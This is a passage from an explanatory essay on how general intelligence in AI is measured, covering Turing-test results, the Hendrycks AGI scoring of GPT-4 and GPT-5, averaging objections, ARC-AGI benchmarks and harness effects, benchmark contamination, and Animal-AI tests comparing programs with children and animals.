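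| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The median game had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

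If judges had found no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person, they would have picked each as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means they did notice a difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. GPT-4.5 with its persona fitted their idea of a human chat partner better than the real humans did.

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, so passing is easier in a small sample. With 76 games, any rate above about 41% is enough. Even GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with the online participants, at 42%. The 73% rate is much stronger evidence, because it comes from 254 games and is well above 50% in both groups.

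A program can pass because its text resembles a person's or because judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. A simple statistical classifier using features such as typos, punctuation and length could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. When human judges compared a person's answer with GPT-5's, they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the person's, and GPT-5 was much better than the judges at this task.

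The experiment used single written answers, and a live chat with a persona might leave fewer clues. But it shows that a program can fool human judges even when the clues are still in the text, so whether a program passes depends on who is judging. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finland and asks whether the same model would pass in other social worlds.

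The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment could ask about anything, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the messages. The students among them asked more logic and mathematics questions and did better, but they also did better with nearly every other strategy.

The programs' ranking is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures general intelligence. GPT-4o can write code and translate between dozens of languages, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argue that language models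 already have general intelligence, treat passing the test as the lowest of three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego.

Keeping up an open-ended imitation is still an achievement, and programs failed at it for decades. A harder version of the test could also give more evidence about learning. For example, a judge could invent a card game, teach it to both partners and play several rounds with each. A program that learned the game as quickly as the person would have shown an ability to learn as well as a convincing style.

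### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues use "general intelligence" in the breadth sense, but their list comes from research on general intelligence in the statistical sense.

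They adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10 of the 100 points in the total score, and divided those points among narrower abilities. For reasoning, for example, four points are for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback.

For each narrow ability, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a task, usually adapted from a test for people, and give examples. They sometimes also name a dataset, though they usually treat a good score on it as necessary but not sufficient. A grader decides whether a system can do the task, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score less dependent on any one benchmark, which may cover a task badly or appear in a model's training data. To guard against such contamination, they recommend rewording questions or using similar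 new ones. They accept the disadvantage that two graders can arrive at different totals.

The table gives their scores from October 2025 for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
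| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
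| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name a colour as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 are for handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Most of the rest are for reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

GPT-5 scored zero on only one of the ten abilities, storing long-term memories. Within other abilities, it scored zero for avoiding invented facts, adapting to feedback in the card-sorting task, visual reasoning, and judging rhythm and music. It also scored zero on seven of the ten speed tests.

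The memory score is zero because a language model's network normally stays the same while people use it. The model can use what is in its current conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software saves notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such workarounds, including searching the web to make up for unreliable recall, make models look more general than they are. They call them "capability contortions".

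It isn't obvious that a test should exclude such aids, since people also use notebooks and libraries, though a person with a notebook can learn to do without it. Hendrycks and colleagues' practical objection is stronger. Putting everything a model needs to remember into one long conversation takes a lot of computation, and they say it fails for tasks that build up over days or weeks.

They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. At least 28 of the 100 points require sight or hearing: ten each for vision and hearing, and eight for the parts of working memory that use images or sound. Helen Keller, who lost both senses as an infant and later wrote a dozen books, could not have scored above 72%. Without those 28 points, GPT-4 would score 27 of 72, or 38%, and GPT-5 would score 45 of 72, or 63%.

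### The objection to averaging

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that such a system isn't general, because abilities depend on each other and the weakest one can hold back the rest. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

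Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for n abilities, from 0 to 100, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

Suppose a system scores 100 on five abilities and 20 on the other five. Its arithmetic mean is 60. Its geometric mean is √(100 × 20), or about 45, because each score appears equally often. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (5/100 + 5/20), or about 33. For a system that scored 60 on every ability, all three means would be 60.

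Fourati's final score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which comes to about 45 for the uneven system. He then applies the same method to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five abilities at 100, five at 20 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 45 |
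| GPT-4 (2023) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati gets 16 because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on which number he uses. To get 16, the replacement has to be about 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 100. If it were 1, the geometric mean would be about 39, and Fourati's score for GPT-5 would rise from 24 to about 36. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten for each ability, so their scores can't distinguish 0.0001 from 1.

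GPT-5's score of 24 by Fourati's formula is low mostly because of one of the ten abilities, storing memories. Fourati also imagines a model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for that ability. Its arithmetic mean would be 61 instead of 58, but its score by his formula would be about 55 instead of 24.

Whether one missing ability should count for that much depends on what general intelligence means. In 1953 surgeons removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation and do crosswords. He clearly still had general intelligence if that means a broad range of abilities, though Fourati's formula would give him a very low score. But if it means the ability to learn, he had lost something essential, because he could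 solve a new problem but could not build on the solution the next day.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to the 24 his measure gives it than to 58. But scores on different tests don't have to agree, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed the comparison. His measure also combines capability with generality, so a system that scored 24 on every ability would tie with GPT-5, even though its abilities would be much more even and it would be much less capable at most things.

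The two sides disagree less than their totals suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can hide a serious weakness, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. Those scores already show that GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics and retains nothing from one day to the next, and averaging them by any method adds no information.

### Levels of generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating systems separately by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems do at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. They rated Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT as an emerging AGI.

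In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) find the scheme useful because it separates narrow superhuman systems from general ones and treats AGI as a path rather than a single threshold. But they say it leaves open which tasks count and how to sample them. It also grades performance finely but classifies systems only as narrow or general, so it can't show whether one system is slightly more general than another.

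In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel described AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality. They rated each property on its own scale, so generality comes in degrees and each agent gets a profile instead of a single rank. A self-driving car, for example, has a lot of autonomy but little generality. They wanted to help people govern AI agents, which requires knowing how widely an agent can operate but not whether it matches a person. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions that include autonomy and learning but not generality, so a system can be an agent under its definition without being general.

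### Which humans set the standard

Fletcher and Khan quote two companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google's requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. They point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average, or humanity as a whole. Majumdar adds that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, so "human level" has no fixed reference point unless someone specifies these too.

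Few adults would meet even an average standard on every ability. Suppose there are ten abilities, each with a test that half of adults would pass. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would pass all ten tests. Scores on human tests typically correlate at about 0.5. With that correlation, about one adult in eleven would pass all ten, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

This follows if each score is the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten tests and one specific to that test, and the pass mark is zero. A person passes every test only if the negative of the shared part is smaller than all ten specific parts, and so is the smallest of eleven similar random numbers. This happens one time in eleven.

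A system that is exactly average at everything would match or beat most people's overall record. Scoring 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is harder still, because it requires mastery of all ten abilities, and they say this standard doesn't describe an ordinary college graduate. Giving the same tasks to a few hundred adults would make the models' scores much easier to interpret. GPT-5's 57% would be closer to typical human performance if many adults scored 80% than if nearly all of them scored 98%.

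GPT-5's results depend heavily on the standard used. In the fifteen-minute Turing test, judges who chatted with it and a stranger picked it as the human more than half of the time. But it earned little more than half of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, which measures software against a well-educated adult.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Mitchell's warning that a high exam mark is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person applies to these tests too. For example, people who know many words tend to reason well, partly because both depend on how quickly someone learns from what they read and hear. A vocabulary test can therefore give some indication of a person's reasoning in a few minutes. But a file containing a dictionary would get full marks, and nobody would conclude that it could reason. Similarly, repeating a list of digits is a good test of memory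 in people because they can hold only a few at once, whereas a computer can store millions.

GPT-5's profile shows the same problem in a real system. It had perfect scores in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing memories. A person with those perfect scores can normally remember what happened yesterday, so an examiner would rarely bother to check. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by testing each ability separately, so they don't have to infer one from another. But the problem can recur within each ability. A model that solves the sample problems in algebra may not have the other algebra skills that a person with the same score would have.

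The list may also be incomplete. Researchers identified these abilities, like the factors in animal test batteries, by studying how individuals differ, so they would have missed any ability that all adults share equally. A machine might lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues include some things that nearly everyone can do, such as knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, but nobody knows how many others are missing.

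Fletcher and Khan point out that most benchmarks contain well-defined tasks, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing or the rules are unclear. A system can do extremely well on these benchmarks and still do badly in those situations.

To check whether a human test measures the same thing in models, researchers could give it to many people and many models, and see whether the same questions are hard for both and whether scores on the same groups of questions are correlated. They could then test whether the scores predict a model's success at new tasks as well as they predict a person's. If they did, it would be reasonable to interpret the two sets of scores in the same way. A much weaker prediction for models would suggest that they had reached their scores in a different way.

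### Whether such a test could credit an animal

No animal could pass the Turing test, because none can type a conversation. A one-year-old child couldn't either, although the child will learn thousands of things over the next few years. An animal would also score very low on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which depend heavily on schooling, account for 30 points, and most of the other tasks come with instructions in words.

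Yet animals can do simple versions of some tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero. The chimpanzees that learned to work the peanut machine had stored a procedure in long-term memory, and a rat can remember where it found food the day before. The pigeons in the reversal task had to adjust when the rule changed without warning, which the card-sorting task also requires.

A fairer test would turn each ability into tasks that need no words and suit the animal's body and motives. Herrmann and colleagues did something similar for apes and two-year-old children, and the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks. Such a test could credit an animal with some human abilities. But as long as the list covers only human abilities, an animal gets no credit for abilities that people lack, such as a bat's ability to find insects in the dark by their echoes.

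## Tests made of unfamiliar tasks

Most of the tests in the last two sections use kinds of tasks that appear many times in a language model's training data. A good score could come from a general ability to learn or from a large store of narrow skills. Some researchers therefore build tests from tasks that the subject has never seen, where stored skills should help little.

### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that a developer can give a program skill at any one task, either by writing the solution into it or by supplying enough training data. His extreme example is a table that lists situations in a video game with a good response to each. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar entry and copies its response. With enough entries, the program could master any video game, but entries for one game would never help it with another.

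OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. OpenAI let the public play against it, and within days people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. The program had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. In simplified form, his score for a system that has reached a certain level of skill at a task is

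GD / (P + E)

P is how much of the solution the system's prior knowledge supplies, and E is how much relevant information it takes in during practice. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution the practice doesn't reveal. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.4, and both start with a P of 0.1. If the first needs an E of 0.1 and the second an E of 0.7, the first scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A system's intelligence is its average score over a range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each task.

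Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as the Legg–Hutter measure does. A practical test can only try to hold some of them steady, by giving every subject the same few examples and using tasks that need only knowledge all subjects share. The tasks also have to be new to the developer. Otherwise, the developer can work out the solution and build it into the software, and the test then measures the developer's intelligence.

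### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. It can turn a test of skill into a test of memory without anyone intending to cheat.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, contains 500 problems from public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. But the original fixes are also public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the problem's ID, and its output included the line numbers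 of the change.

The auditors also examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly hidden tests that required something the description never mentioned. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only". While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer with only the description would have had to guess the name.

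The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. The audit shows that this score can't be trusted to measure skill alone, though not how much of it came from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

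### One ARC puzzle

Chollet's own test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for testing, and he kept 200 of the test puzzles private. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a much simpler version, in which R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

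```
             Before          After
Example 1    . R . . . B     . . . . R B
Example 2    B . . R . .     B R . . . .
```

Several rules fit the first example. Red might move three squares to the right, move to the fifth square, or move until it touches blue. In the second example red moves two squares to the left and stops in the second square, so of these rules only the last fits both.

Suppose the test grid is a single column, with red at the top, three empty squares below it and blue at the bottom. Neither example contains any vertical movement, so the solver has to infer that the rule doesn't depend on direction. The right answer is a column of the same height with red in the fourth square. In the 2019 version, the solver gets three attempts, and an answer with even one wrong square counts as wrong.

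The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, a set of basic ideas that people seem to be born with. These include the ideas that objects persist and stay in one piece, that agents pursue goals, and that small collections have a number. Chollet says that other animals, especially primates, share most of this knowledge. ARC is therefore less biased against a chimpanzee than a written exam would be, though the chimpanzee would still have to learn to draw an answer.

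### What versions 2 and 3 changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. Some puzzles require several steps, for example, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, reports that people take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the first version (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When it launched version 2, the foundation reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025).

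ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. This was the first major change of format since 2019 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

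The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and a program takes a actions, the program scores (h/a)², so it gets 25% if it needs twice as many actions as people and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. It ensured this by testing each game on ten people and keeping it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The baseline h also leaves out everyone who failed the level. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that the average person got about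 64% of the first version's public test puzzles right.

### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

| Version | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
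| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's context management | 100% |

ARC Prize (2026) reported in its launch announcement that frontier AI scored 0.26% on version 3, and the revised paper gives the best model 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a model could score about 0.5% by finishing, as efficiently as people do, only the first level in four of the 55 games.

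Semafor reported that Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a major milestone but does not claim that it is AGI. Astra's score of 62.7% is below the official human baseline but probably above the average person's score, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% is about right.

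Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The competition entries are special-purpose systems that run without an internet connection, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. Four teams passed 85% on version 2, the threshold for its main prize. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the team also came second on version 3, 1.4 percentage points behind first place.

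### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 keeps only the notes that the model writes for itself. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its 99.9% score came from a lower effort setting. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

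OpenAI had already found out why this matters by watching Sol play. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

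Neither of these changes told Sol anything about the games, so the model already had most of the ability needed to work them out. Under the official harness, Sol, like Henry Molaison, could reason about a problem but could hardly build on that reasoning later. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too.

But choosing what to write down is also part of solving a problem, and Astra had the chance to do it on the standard harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. Both scores are useful if we say which system each describes. Astra scored 62.7% with a notebook and 98.6% with a working memory that its developer designed for it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use that software. This makes the higher score a poor way to compare companies,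 but it doesn't show that Astra failed to learn the games.

A harness can also contain strategies that people worked out. Before the launch, a team at Duke University with access to three public games built a harness, and the foundation then tried it on the other public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A harness that supplies only memory should help with many kinds of game, whereas a strategy helps only in games it suits. Testing harnesses on games their designers have never seen is therefore a good way to tell the two kinds apart.

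Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. A claim like this is hard to interpret unless the games were private, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made.

Under the scoring rule, a model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people, because (1/1.26)² is about 0.63, or by playing as well as people on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize reports that current models are closer to the second pattern, and that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's lower score on the standard harness is therefore probably due to levels it never worked out.

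### Practice on similar puzzles

A private puzzle can be new in its details but still very similar to what a model was trained on. The foundation found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that did not mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

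Developers can go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, though perhaps not deliberately.

The scores are still informative after such practice, because the model has to find the right rule for a puzzle it hasn't seen. But that rule may combine pieces it already knows. In Chollet's formula, P has gone up and GD has gone down. The score then shows how widely the model can apply what it learned about ARC puzzles, and is weaker evidence of whether it could learn something quite different. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that a test built so closely around one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead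 of general intelligence.

Specialised programs show that the worry is justified. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half. He reports that it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in version 1 and 7% in version 2. It had learned only from ARC puzzles and can't do anything else. By Chollet's standard it may be an efficient learner, since it needed so little data, but only over a tiny range of tasks.

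The competition winners also show that a high score isn't enough by itself to establish general intelligence, since a program built for these puzzles can score 91.25% on version 2. The same score is better evidence when it comes from a model that also does many other things and whose developer didn't prepare it for the test. Outsiders usually can't check whether the developer did.

The foundation designed version 3 to make preparation harder. It published only 25 games, kept 110 private and made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. It also avoided resemblances to existing video games and checked how similar its own games were to each other. It counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. This rule is lenient. If each solution takes 100 lines, a program for both would have to take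 100 lines or fewer for the games to count as too similar, so a second game that needed only ten extra lines would pass.

Real games can also provide new tasks. OpenAI says that Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended, so Sol could not have learned the game itself in training. But the game is a sequel, and Sol had probably read a great deal about the first one.

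A training experiment would show more directly whether practice spoils the test. Researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, then test both on ARC and on another kind of unfamiliar task. If the practised copy did better only on ARC, the practice would have taught it a narrow skill. If it also learned the other task faster, the practice would have improved a more general ability, which its ARC score would partly reflect.

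### What cost per task adds

Two systems can get the same score even if one tests a million possible rules on each puzzle and the other finds the right one almost immediately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. o3's 87.5% score on version 1 required a great deal of computing power, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*.

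Astra cost about $26,000 to run on the 55 semi-private games with the standard harness at maximum effort, or $475 a game. Its run with the adapter, which scored 99.9%, cost about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

That makes Astra about 27 times as expensive as a person, before the bonus. But most of a tester's pay was for their time. If we count only the energy a person's brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates would cost 0.067 cents a game as electricity, Astra is about 500,000 times as expensive.

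Cost is also a poor measure of how efficiently a system learned. Vakde's 67 cents covered all of his network's training, whereas Astra's cost excluded the training that made it able to play. Prices also fall as hardware improves, even if the model stays the same.

The number of actions is closer to what Chollet means by experience. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the count includes only moves in the game, so a model can use fewer actions by computing more between them. In a separate test with programming tools, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze game, added others for the guards and patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. It could then try out plans without making a move in the game. People also plan in their heads, but they can't simulate thousands of moves exactly. Astra's low action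 counts therefore show that it needed little experience of the game, but they don't measure its total effort.

### Animal tasks for software

ARC tests software with puzzles that people invented for people. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced an environment of the same name, which uses tasks from research on animals instead. The software controls a simple body in a simulated arena, sees what is in front of it, and has to find food. The arena can contain ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and pushable boxes.

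In a detour task, the food is visible behind a transparent wall, and the subject has to move away from the food to get around the wall. In a hidden-object task, the food rolls out of sight and the subject has to look in the right place. In a tool task, the subject has to use one object to reach or release the food. Researchers tested animals on all of these problems in laboratories long before anyone gave them to software.

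In the organisers' 2019 competition, entrants could use the arena and its parts to build as many practice tasks as they liked, but they didn't see the tests. Even the best programs did much worse than children in seven of the ten categories, according to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024). The exceptions were simple food retrieval, remembering the surroundings and comparing amounts.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with the programs'. The children and the programs were about equally good at simple navigation. The programs were much worse at detours, at finding hidden food and at working out where food must be by ruling out other places. Both did badly on the tasks that required tools.

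These results show that the programs had learned to move around without learning much about objects. They don't show who learned faster, because the children had spent years handling real objects, and many had probably played video games, while the programs had practised only in the arena. Comparing the children's and the programs' first attempts would instead be unfair to the programs.

Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) later put three language models in control of the simulated body: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with short commands to turn or move. They completed some of the tasks with no training in the arena, but children did better. Their success is more interesting than that of the 2019 programs, since nobody had trained these models to find simulated food. But all three predate the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3,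 so we can infer little from their results about what current models could do.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a later version of the arena and the learning programs that come with it. *Articulated Animal AI* gives the subject a body with limbs. This makes the simulation more like an animal's life, but a program that has located the food may now fail to reach it because it can't walk properly.

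### How control tasks expose shortcuts

A program can pass an animal test by using a shortcut, just as the horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by watching people's heads. In a hidden-object task, it might go to the last place where the food was visible. This works whenever the food stops just out of sight, even if the program has not learned that hidden objects still exist.

Suppose three programs each start on a ledge and can jump down on either side, but can't go back to try the other. The first keeps track of hidden food, the second goes to where the food disappeared, and the third jumps at random unless it can see the food. The table shows how often each would succeed.

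| Task | Tracks hidden food | Goes where food disappeared | Guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The food stays in view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The food stops just behind the left end of a long screen | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The food disappears at the left end and rolls to the right end | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The third task, unlike the second, can distinguish a program that tracks the food from one that uses the shortcut. The first task is also useful, because if a program fails when the food is in plain view, its other failures may have nothing to do with hidden objects.

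In 2024 Voudouris and colleagues used this approach to test two kinds of learning program, along with children, random movement and programs with hand-written rules. The children did well on both the hidden-object tasks and the control tasks. The learning programs had mixed results, which overall gave no good evidence that they understood that hidden objects continue to exist. Someone who looked only at their successes could have concluded that they did.

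ARC-AGI-3 has a similar control for luck. Its designers had programs press keys at random and aimed to reject any level that such a program would finish more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they made some exceptions for first levels. This doesn't rule out success by cleverer searches. In an early competition, the winning program learned which actions tended to change the picture and used this to guide its search for solutions. It scored 12.58%, mostly without understanding the goals, while the strongest language models were scoring close to zero.

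### What a decisive test would need

Animal-AI comes closest to a test that an animal, a person and a program could all take, because researchers can build the same arena in wood or in software. But its existing tests are now public, so anyone testing a new language model has to write new ones. Ideally, they would write them after the model's training ends and keep them private until everyone has finished taking them.

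Equal prior experience is much harder to arrange. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) came close with newly hatched chicks. They raised each chick alone with a small object, which it treated as a companion. The chicks watched the object disappear, then chose between two screens, only one of which was large enough to hide it. They consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch the object. Because the researchers controlled the chicks' short lives so closely, practice with objects is an unlikely explanation. Nobody can control a child's experience this closely, but developers could control a model's by training it on a known collection of material.

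When researchers can't give subjects equal experience, they could compare each subject with itself. They might find one rule similar to those the subject already knows and another that is unlike them, then count the trials needed to learn each. Suppose a rat takes 20 trials to learn the familiar rule and 200 to learn the unfamiliar one, while a model takes 2 and 100. The model learns both rules faster, but it needs 50 times as many trials for the unfamiliar rule, while the rat needs only 10 times as many. The model's speed would therefore depend more on what it already knew than the rat's would. The comparison would be fair only if the two rules were about equally hard for a subject new to both.

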